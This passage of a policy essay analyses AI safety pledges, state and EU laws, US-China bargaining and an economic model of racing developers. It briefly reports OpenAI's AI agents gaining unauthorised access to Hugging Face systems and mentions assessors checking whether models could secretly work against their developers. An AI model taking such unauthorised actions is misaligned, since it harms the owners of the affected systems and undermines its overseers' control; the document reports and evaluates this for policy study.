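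These texts also change quickly. Anthropic published four revisions between April and July 2026. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and in August 2026 it committed to revising it. Yet it rated Astra Critical in September while still directing readers to the 2025 version, and it doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and says the company is working on a framework for this. It is not known whether OpenAI will keep the rival clause when it revises its framework.

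### Whom each pledge and law covers

One way to test whether a pledge or law still works after a change of leader is to apply it to two hypothetical leaders: a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, and an American start-up that has the best model but little revenue.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Enforcement | Chinese open-weight leader | US start-up with little revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
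| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies that sign, 16 at launch | None | Z.ai signed; DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not | Only if it signs |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Member companies | None by law | Only if it joins | Only if it joins |
| White House Accord (2026) | Six companies that signed | None by law | No | Only if it signs |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; strictest duties normally start at 10²⁵ training operations | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
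| EU code of practice (2025) | Companies that sign | Through the Act | Only if it signs, but the Act still applies | Only if it signs, but the Act still applies |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations; full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Possibly on paper, but hard to enforce | Basic duties only, without these penalties |
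| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, as in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Possibly on paper, but hard to enforce | No |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Yes, by Chinese regulators | Its public services in China, but not copies run abroad | Only if it serves the public in China |

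### Pledges with a list of names

The most demanding commitments are those made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where companies promised to publish safety frameworks and name the risks they would consider intolerable. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below the intolerable level. The promise has no exception for a company that is falling behind its competitors. But companies choose their own thresholds, and nobody can penalise one that ignores them. Mistral and xAI signed, and both received an F in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index.

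The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group for sharing research and warnings. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in 2024. Members' work against distillation suggests that they can share warnings quickly through the forum, but its rules do not limit what members may release.

The newer White House Accord on Super Intelligence names its members in the same way. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company sets controls on what its models can do during training and deployment, including controls to stop them hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and so does an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes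 sure the company fixes any problems.

All three companies that have led Epoch AI's index since 2023 signed the accord, so it still covers the leader when the lead passes from one to another. It doesn't cover a newcomer that hasn't signed. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Neither company leads the index, but the list of signatories evidently depends on who was willing to sign as well as who is near the frontier.

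The accord asks each company to check its own controls but doesn't set a standard they must meet. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for Congress to turn the steps into law later. Until then, two companies could both pass an audit with very different safeguards, and the company with the less demanding safeguards would finish sooner. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

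Trump called the accord "morally binding", but his remarks that day may have worked against it. "You're going to have a winner and a loser," he told the signatories, according to IANS, adding that there would probably be no second place. In the formal models, companies cut the most corners when they believe that a slight lead wins everything. The speech gave developers no reason to slow down, though it may not change much, because they already have their own views about what winning is worth.

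The accord has had some visible effect. On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking them to its commitments under the accord. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods for assessors and a way to resolve disputes. But two weeks before it signed the accord, OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators in reply to Amodei's essay, so the accord probably reinforced the plan rather than caused it.

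### Laws with thresholds

A law can bind a company that would never have signed a voluntary commitment. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most capable models must test for and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers that publish their models' weights are normally exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but not for models in this class. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

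The EU code of practice describes one way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. A new leader therefore can't escape the law by refusing to sign, which is the main advantage of backing a voluntary code with a legal threshold.

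Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger because followers often need less of it than leaders did. DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of thumb, six times the parameters times the tokens, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and about 3 per cent of California's. Reinforcement learning added little, so R1, the Chinese model that most alarmed the American industry, would have fallen below both thresholds. The Commission can designate a smaller model as systemic if it judges the model capable enough, but somebody has to notice the model and make the case for designating it.

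California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must publicly describe their models and report serious incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and only they face the law's civil penalties.

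The revenue test adds a delay that matters when leaders change often. If a start-up released the best model in the world in February 2027 and earned $2 billion by December, it would not become a large developer under the law until January 2028. OpenAI's longest stay in the lead since GPT-4 lasted 216 days, so the start-up could take the lead and lose it before the full duties applied. A company that used its model only for its own research might never reach the revenue threshold. New York's RAISE Act has a similar revenue test in its final form. These limits understandably spare small companies that can't afford a large compliance department, but they exempt companies based on size rather than risk.

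A large Chinese company such as Alibaba would easily pass the revenue test, while a younger one such as DeepSeek might not. An American state would also have trouble collecting a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the country. The fines are small for an established American leader. At the $40 billion annual revenue rate reported in August, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Publicity and the risk of further lawsuits probably do more than the fines to make such a company comply.

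SB 53 requires large developers to keep their own safety commitments but doesn't specify what those commitments should be. A company that makes an important change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. The law therefore wouldn't stop a company from adding a rival clause or using one it had already published.

The safety framework a company publishes to comply with the law may also differ from its better-known voluntary one. Anthropic handles the requirements of California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance framework in May, covering both SB 53 and the European code, and noted that some practices in its voluntary Preparedness Framework go beyond what the law requires. A company that lost the lead could loosen such practices without breaking the law.

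China's rules have a different gap. The 2023 measures regulate generative AI services for the public in mainland China, and much of their text concerns what the services may generate. They cover Moonshot's chatbot in Beijing, but not a copy of Kimi K3 running on a server in Brazil. The export ban that the Ministry of Commerce proposed in October 2026 would narrow this gap, since it would apply to some models before they leave the country.

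Older laws have no threshold. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company had identified.

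The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. A court could in principle do the same to a start-up with no revenue. But such lawsuits usually follow an accident and can take years, during which the lead may pass between several companies.

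Bonta also argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If the court agrees, companies could face penalties for breaking voluntary promises, even where no AI law enforces them. They might respond by keeping their promises, or by making vaguer ones with more exceptions. A new leader that had promised nothing would be the least exposed to this kind of claim.

### Which designs survive

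Pledges signed by named companies still apply when one signatory overtakes another as leader. They are weakest when a new firm arrives that hasn't signed. Signatories could prepare for this by agreeing in advance what a newcomer must do to join and how they will respond if it refuses.

At present, AI developers would mostly have to improvise their response to a rival releasing a model without safeguards. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies' frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how developers would respond together when prevention fails. It proposes that they share their plans in advance, including how they would turn a warning into a decision. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both explained what they would do about such a model, neither would have to guess whether the other was about to lower its safeguards.

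Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead has a different weakness, because it binds only Anthropic rather than whichever developer is leading. Suppose Anthropic were six months ahead and holding back a highly capable model when OpenAI overtook it. Anthropic's promise would lapse, and OpenAI's framework contains no promise to be more careful when it is ahead. Nobody would then have a duty to wait, although the danger would be as high as before. If every frontier developer adopted Anthropic's clause, the duty would pass to each new leader. This would be useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the leader can lower the risk by waiting.

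Even a shared clause would fail in a close race, because no company would have a significant lead. A rule based on what a model can do would avoid this problem. For example, it could require every developer to show the same safeguards before releasing a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon, regardless of the developer's rank or how far behind its rivals were. The rule would need reliable tests for that capability and a regulator that can act on the results within weeks.

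OpenAI has moved towards this design. On 30 November 2026 it proposed common capability thresholds and asked that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. One aim is to keep careful companies from losing out commercially. Such a rule would remove much of OpenAI's case for its rival clause if it applied to every rival.

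A Chinese developer that publishes its weights would be the hardest to include. The EU AI Act formally covers such a company, and the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market. But that order would come after publication, when many people inside and outside Europe already have copies. The only way to prevent this is to withhold the weights, and for a model trained in China, only the developer or the Chinese government can decide to do that.

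## Can the United States and China reach agreements while the gap between them is changing?

A limit that covers both American and Chinese developers requires both governments to agree. Each government's bargaining position depends on how far China lags and whether it expects that lag to grow or shrink. One American company overtaking another matters much less, because an American company leads either way.

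### Bargaining when power is shifting

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in the causes of war. War destroys things that both sides want, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that one reason they sometimes fail is that a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its new strength later, because no higher authority can enforce the promise. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

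Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states divide something worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A war in either year gives the winner everything from then on but destroys 10 per cent of the value. State A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only a 20 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 2 × 0.9, or 1.44, to A. If A keeps the peace, state B can give it at most 1 this year. Next year B needs to offer only 0.18, because that is all A could expect from a war by then. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.18 to A, so A fights now.

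Both states would do better under a treaty that gave A three-quarters of the total each year than from a war. A would receive 1.5, and B would receive 0.5 instead of the 0.36 it expects from a war. But B could break the treaty next year and keep 0.82, and A knows this.

Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war that had seemed unrelated, including preventive wars and wars started to gain the advantage of striking first. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is large and fast compared with the losses from fighting. If A's chance of winning fell only to 60 per cent, B's best offer would be worth 1.54, and A would keep the peace.

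### Who gains from a freeze, and who prefers to wait

Without an agreement on AI, the usual result is more racing, though the race could also make war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a state might become quick to attack in a crisis if it feared that a rival's AI would soon neutralise its nuclear weapons. The paper notes that Fearon himself doubts AI could do this, because he expects countermeasures to protect the weapons.

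A limit on AI can favour either country, depending on its design. The table is based on an American lead of seven months, which is about 8 points on Epoch AI's index at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, and on the assumption that both countries advance at that pace unless the agreement stops them.

| Agreement | What happens to the American lead |
|---|---|
| Both countries freeze | It stays at 8 points |
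| Both slow to 7 points a year | It stays at 8 points, but China now needs almost 14 months to cover them |
| Both stop at a ceiling 7 points above the current American frontier | It disappears after about 13 months |

A leader would prefer a freeze or an equal speed limit, while a follower would prefer a ceiling. The ceiling works like the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the follower races until it catches up and then both slow down.

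Expectations about the gap matter as much as its current size. A follower that expects to catch up soon has a reason to refuse a freeze now and seek better terms later. A leader that expects the follower to catch up has a reason to want the freeze sooner, but it must also consider whether the follower would still respect the freeze once it could overtake. If both sides expect the gap to widen, the follower has a reason to want the freeze sooner and the leader has a reason to wait.

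The gap appeared to be widening by December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It estimates that the lag could reach nine months if American companies prevent distillation. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its methods, so part of the apparent widening may come from the new tests.

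China might then gain from an early agreement and the United States from waiting. But Chinese leaders may expect their own chips to reverse the trend. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that 2027 would be a critical year for showing whether Chinese chips can support long training runs. If each government expects its position to improve, neither has much reason to sign. Similarly, Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states disagree about their relative strength because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

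### The Washington Naval Treaty

Rival powers have accepted unequal limits before. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000 (60 per cent as much), and France and Italy 175,000 each.

Japan had asked for 70 per cent but accepted less, partly because the United States could have outbuilt it by far more in an unlimited race. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. A follower that expects to fall further behind may therefore accept a fixed ratio, especially if the leader makes a concession on something else.

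The treaty stopped the battleship race for more than a decade, but it didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the navies built more of those. By 1934 Japan would no longer accept a lower limit than the United States and Britain, and it asked for a common ceiling. Both countries refused. Japan gave notice that December that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended two years later. Shifting power was only part of the cause. Japan had also invaded Manchuria in 1931, and opponents of naval limits had gained influence in its government.

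AI negotiators would recognise the terms of this dispute, but ships are much easier to verify than AI models. A battleship took about three years to build in a dockyard that foreign officers and journalists could watch. Japan and Italy understated the weight of some cruisers, but they couldn't hide the ships. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. An inspector could identify a large data centre by its buildings and power supply but still not know whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

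AI also changes faster. The naval treaty required a country to give two years' notice before leaving. In two years, the AI frontier moves about 28 points on Epoch AI's index, considerably more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. A notice period would protect the other side only if that side could check that the departing country hadn't already started work the agreement restricts.

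Another difference is that the governments that signed the naval treaty ordered the warships themselves. Private companies build frontier models, so each government would first have to impose the limit on its own companies. A navy also couldn't copy a battleship quickly, but anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model as soon as they have enough chips.

### What the two governments want

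The American government has refused to slow AI development. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and wouldn't allow anyone to stifle it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also called for careful management of AI's "bad elements". House Speaker Mike Johnson had said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China.

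The US administration's AI Action Plan says the country is in a race for "global dominance". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues instead that military AI has no finish line, so any lead is temporary unless the leader uses it to disable its rival permanently. The paper adds that describing AI development as a race can start one, because each country sees the other's spending as a threat.

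Chinese commentators agree with Trump that American companies shouldn't slow down for safety's sake, or at least doubt that the companies intend to. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted the researcher Zhang Xiaorong, who called the proposal an attempt to turn "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Other analysts told the newspaper that established companies could afford stricter tests and audits more easily than later entrants. They also noted that Dario Amodei had asked in his essay for tighter chip controls and action against distillation as well as a slowdown.

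The criticism is partly fair, because a leader that wants to slow both itself and its rival is asking the rival to accept second place permanently, as Japan was asked to do. But Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) repeats the analyst Ma Jihua's claim that no company would actually slow down. That claim goes too far, because OpenAI had disclosed a two-week training pause the month before.

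The Chinese government's statements are more diplomatic. Asked about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned on 14 September against fear-mongering and confrontation. Two weeks later, he said the United Nations should be the main channel for global AI governance and China was willing to continue talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). President Xi Jinping has offered to help developing countries build AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

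These proposals would spread AI more widely without limiting how capable it becomes. They suit a follower, which gains more from open sharing than the leader does, just as American resistance to international rules suits a leader. Both positions may be sincere, but their fit with each country's rank suggests that they could change if the ranking did.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements,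 which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI".

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo explains that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on and find technical staff to handle them. One likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

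China already has such a requirement. California's is only a state law, so the federal government would need a reliable way to receive the information. Triolo adds that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive details. A country that reports an accident may reveal what its best model can do, or a weakness the other country could exploit.

On 10 November, Bessent said the governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't take major military action by itself (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should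 involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

This understanding is useful but limited. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two governments also haven't said which military actions are major, or whether a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

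The United States was meanwhile trying to widen its lead. On the day the presidents met, a Commerce Department rule took effect under which certain overseas data centres need a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. Bessent said competition wouldn't affect the military understanding. That may be true of a narrow promise, but it is harder to believe of a broader agreement, because China would have to expect the United States to use any pause to tighten its restrictions.

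United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, but it isn't clear whether it did. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

### Would an American slowdown hand China the lead?

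Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese developers would pull ahead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, drew the opposite policy conclusion from a similar estimate of the lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States was six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

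ChinaTalk argues that China's speed depends partly on America's, though both arguments seem to treat it as independent. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies couldn't save time by following American developers. Distillation is one way they do this, and they may also steal or overhear secrets.

ChinaTalk's estimate is the lag measured by Epoch AI plus the time saved by following the leader. The second figure comes mainly from the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation recovers about half of a 13-month lead. ChinaTalk then considers two kinds of slowdown.

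The US government could limit the inputs to AI development by restricting companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability requires several times more computing power.

The Institute's figures can also be used to estimate how much a limit might shorten America's lead. America's 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, each worth a little over three months. If American companies gave up half of their computing power, their advantage would fall from 13 months to about 10. China's lag would then be about five months if it still made up half of that advantage by following, or about three if following still saved it 6.5 months. If American companies gave up three-quarters, the lag would be about three months on the first assumption, but the lead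 would disappear on the second. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore fairly safe for a moderate cut but much less so for a drastic one.

With longer delays before release, companies keep building more capable models but hold them back for more testing. If following American companies saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies wait an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true gap to stay about the same, or even widen.

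If American companies delayed releases for longer testing, public rankings would understate their lead. A Chinese model six months behind the best unreleased American model could look nearly level with the best released one, and politicians might demand an end to the delays. Longer testing also wouldn't stop companies from using their unreleased models to build better ones.

Neither scenario is a complete pause, but ChinaTalk's figures give a rough idea of how long one could last before the United States lost its lead. The United States would probably still be ahead after a six-month pause, even if having no leader to follow didn't slow China down, but probably not after a 14-month pause, even if China had to do all the work itself. Between those lengths, the result would depend on how much Chinese developers could still learn from models that were already public.

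Recent delays in China are some evidence that its developers depend on distillation and overseas computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. One source said the new computing rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. The reports rely on anonymous sources, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. But if the safeguards work as well as these reports suggest, there is less advantage in holding models back, because Chinese developers are already learning less from released ones.

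ChinaTalk's estimate has other weak points:

- Its headline lag compares public releases. The author separately adds about two months to the American lead for models that companies use internally, which would make the lag about nine months.
- The author believes that other kinds of following add to the time that distillation saves, but this is a judgement.
- The lag is an average. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. That skill matters most for automating AI research and for hacking, so the lead that a slowdown would use up may be smallest where it matters most.

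Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent, according to Sputnik. If the two countries were almost level, even a short American slowdown could put China ahead. But Sputnik doesn't explain how Stanford measured the gap, and a small difference in scores can represent a long lag when models are close to a test's maximum. Epoch AI's index avoids that problem, so it is a better guide to the lag in months.

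Earlier releases give some support to the argument that followers depend on leaders. Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but competitors learned from its release that reasoning models were worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. A leader that races ahead can therefore help its followers too, but slowing down won't undo that help once the discovery is public.

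Ordinary safety tests would delay AI development much less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it is hard to say which side they would help. It estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years, which is higher than ChinaTalk's figure.

Better estimates may not settle the political argument. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that people add China's other strengths to its position in AI whether or not they are relevant. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers are short of advanced chips, which electricity can't replace. If the United States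 tries to get further ahead first without deciding how far is enough, a lead of 14 months may seem no more sufficient than a lead of seven.

### Agreements that depend less on who is ahead

The last step in Amodei's plan, bringing China under similar limits on speed, would be the hardest kind of agreement to reach, but the two governments could agree on several smaller measures first. The table orders these from least to most dependent on which country is ahead.

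| Agreement | How rank affects it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | The leader may have more to reveal | Agreed in September; no public details of how it will work |
| Ban on a narrow use | The losing side may want an exception | Verbal understanding on military decisions |
| Testing before release | The leader's models face new tests first | Exchange of methods planned |
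| Limits on speed or capability | They can preserve or remove the lead | No agreement |

Both countries benefit from a warning about an AI agent that is attacking hospitals, whoever built it. The leading country will probably have the first accidents of a new kind because its models will be the first capable of causing them. It might therefore hesitate to report them, but the follower can expect similar accidents some months later and would want the same help.

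A ban on a narrow use also holds up fairly well when the gap changes. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. DeepSeek-R1 appeared two months later, but it gave neither country a reason to automate launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues warn, however, that automated launch could appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground, citing the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. Broader military bans are more fragile. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy, and waiting for a human would slow those decisions.

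Testing before release delays the leader but doesn't necessarily shrink its lead. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposed for American companies in November, is roughly a third to a half of a 6.5-month lead. The leader would lose little if the follower had to wait as long. If the waiting period also delayed releases, even a follower that didn't have to wait would have fewer new models to learn from. The countries could start by sharing test methods, which doesn't require either to reveal its models. But some tests are themselves sensitive, because a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, contains information that both governments would rather keep secret.

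Agreements to limit speed or capability depend most on who is ahead, because their terms determine who will be ahead later. An equal speed limit would require China to accept its lag, while a ceiling on capability would require the United States to give up its lead. The naval treaty suggests one possible trade, in which China accepts a slower pace and the United States relaxes some of its chip controls. But those chips would help China catch up, and the United States could not take back what China had learned with them if the agreement failed.

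## What would make safety depend less on who is ahead?

A national government can change what its own companies gain by hurrying, but the United States and China can't easily change each other's incentives to hurry. The right policy depends on why the companies hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, distinguishes two reasons. A developer that arrives early is more likely to win the market, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

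### A prize and a shared danger

Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers go through this period at the same time, each dividing its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research always gets 5 per cent. Each developer chooses only how to split the rest, and keeps the same split throughout.

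The monthly risk of a catastrophe has two sources. One is having a capable model, and this risk grows with every month of exposure. The other is training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both risks. Delay therefore exposes people to dangerous models for longer, but developers also know more about safety when they reach the next level of capability. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three developers.

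If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps a business of some value, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much. When three developers are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, but a developer that is a year ahead of both rivals has a 55 per cent chance.

With Gan's numbers, finishing a month earlier raises a developer's expected payoff by about 2.75 per cent, of which 0.25 percentage points come from earlier profits and 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. A developer that waits a month alone removes only a third of the danger that a month's delay by all three would remove. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) by at least 3 × 0.0275, or 0.0825.

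A common rule sets one research share for all three developers to maximise their joint payoff. Somebody wins the prize at any speed, so their only joint gain from hurrying is earlier profits, and the joint payoff includes the danger from all three. The table shows this case and two intermediate ones. The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula.

| What the developers face | Cut in hazard that justifies a month's delay | Capability research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
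|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed helps win the prize, and each counts a third of the danger (the race) | 0.0825 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed helps win the prize, but each counts all the danger from its own research | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect the prize, but each counts a third of the danger | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 11.8% |
| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

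Research does not stop completely at a share of 0.06 per cent. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so by month 69 that share is more computing power than a developer owned at the start. The doubling is a big assumption, since it implies growth of nearly 3,000-fold in under six years.

Gan's estimate of how much danger comes from the contest for the prize depends on which of two causes is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 11.8 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger from its own research, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 per cent of that gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent.

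The order matters because the effects of the causes multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed. The contest therefore adds 0.075 to the first column of the table when developers count a third of the danger, but only 0.025 when they count all of it.

### More developers, or one careful one

In Gan's model, adding developers makes each one race harder, because each has another rival to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the danger. Two developers would devote 11 per cent of their computing power to capability research and face a 53 per cent probability of catastrophe. Four or five would devote 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 per cent probability. These figures assume that extra developers add no danger at a given speed. If each developer does add danger, developers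 may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, up to five developers.

In the model's main case, each year ahead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If a head start mattered half as much, perhaps because customers switched easily to newer AI models, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. Frequent changes of leader could reduce the value of a head start in the same way, although the model can't show such changes because its developers are all level.

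One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule:

| Research share of the restrained developer | Its rivals' research share | Risk if one developer restrains itself | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the model, even a developer that almost stops its research achieves only 27 per cent of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound everyone. Its rivals slow down somewhat in response, but if the prize were smaller, slight restraint by one developer would make the others speed up. A voluntary promise by all three developers to keep to the common speed would also fail, because each could gain by breaking it.

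Extra safety work has a limited effect. If all three developers had to use 25 per cent of their computing power for safety, they would put the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 per cent. With the same share used for safety under a common rule, it would be 4.1 per cent.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord, whose audits leave each company free to choose its speed. In the model, audits could lower the risk by increasing safety work, but neither the audits nor turning the accord's four layers into law would slow the race. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

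If developers immediately published every capability finding, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would move everyone forward, so each would have to account for all the danger its research added. But private research or even a short delay before publication would bring back part of the competition. A newcomer that read everything and published nothing would have an advantage. The model also doesn't include foreign rivals and criminals, who could use the published findings.

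### How far to trust the numbers

These percentages describe an assumed scenario. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so, so the large role of the prize partly follows from that assumption. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap when Gan removes it first, 20 per cent when Gan removes it second, and 44 per cent on average.

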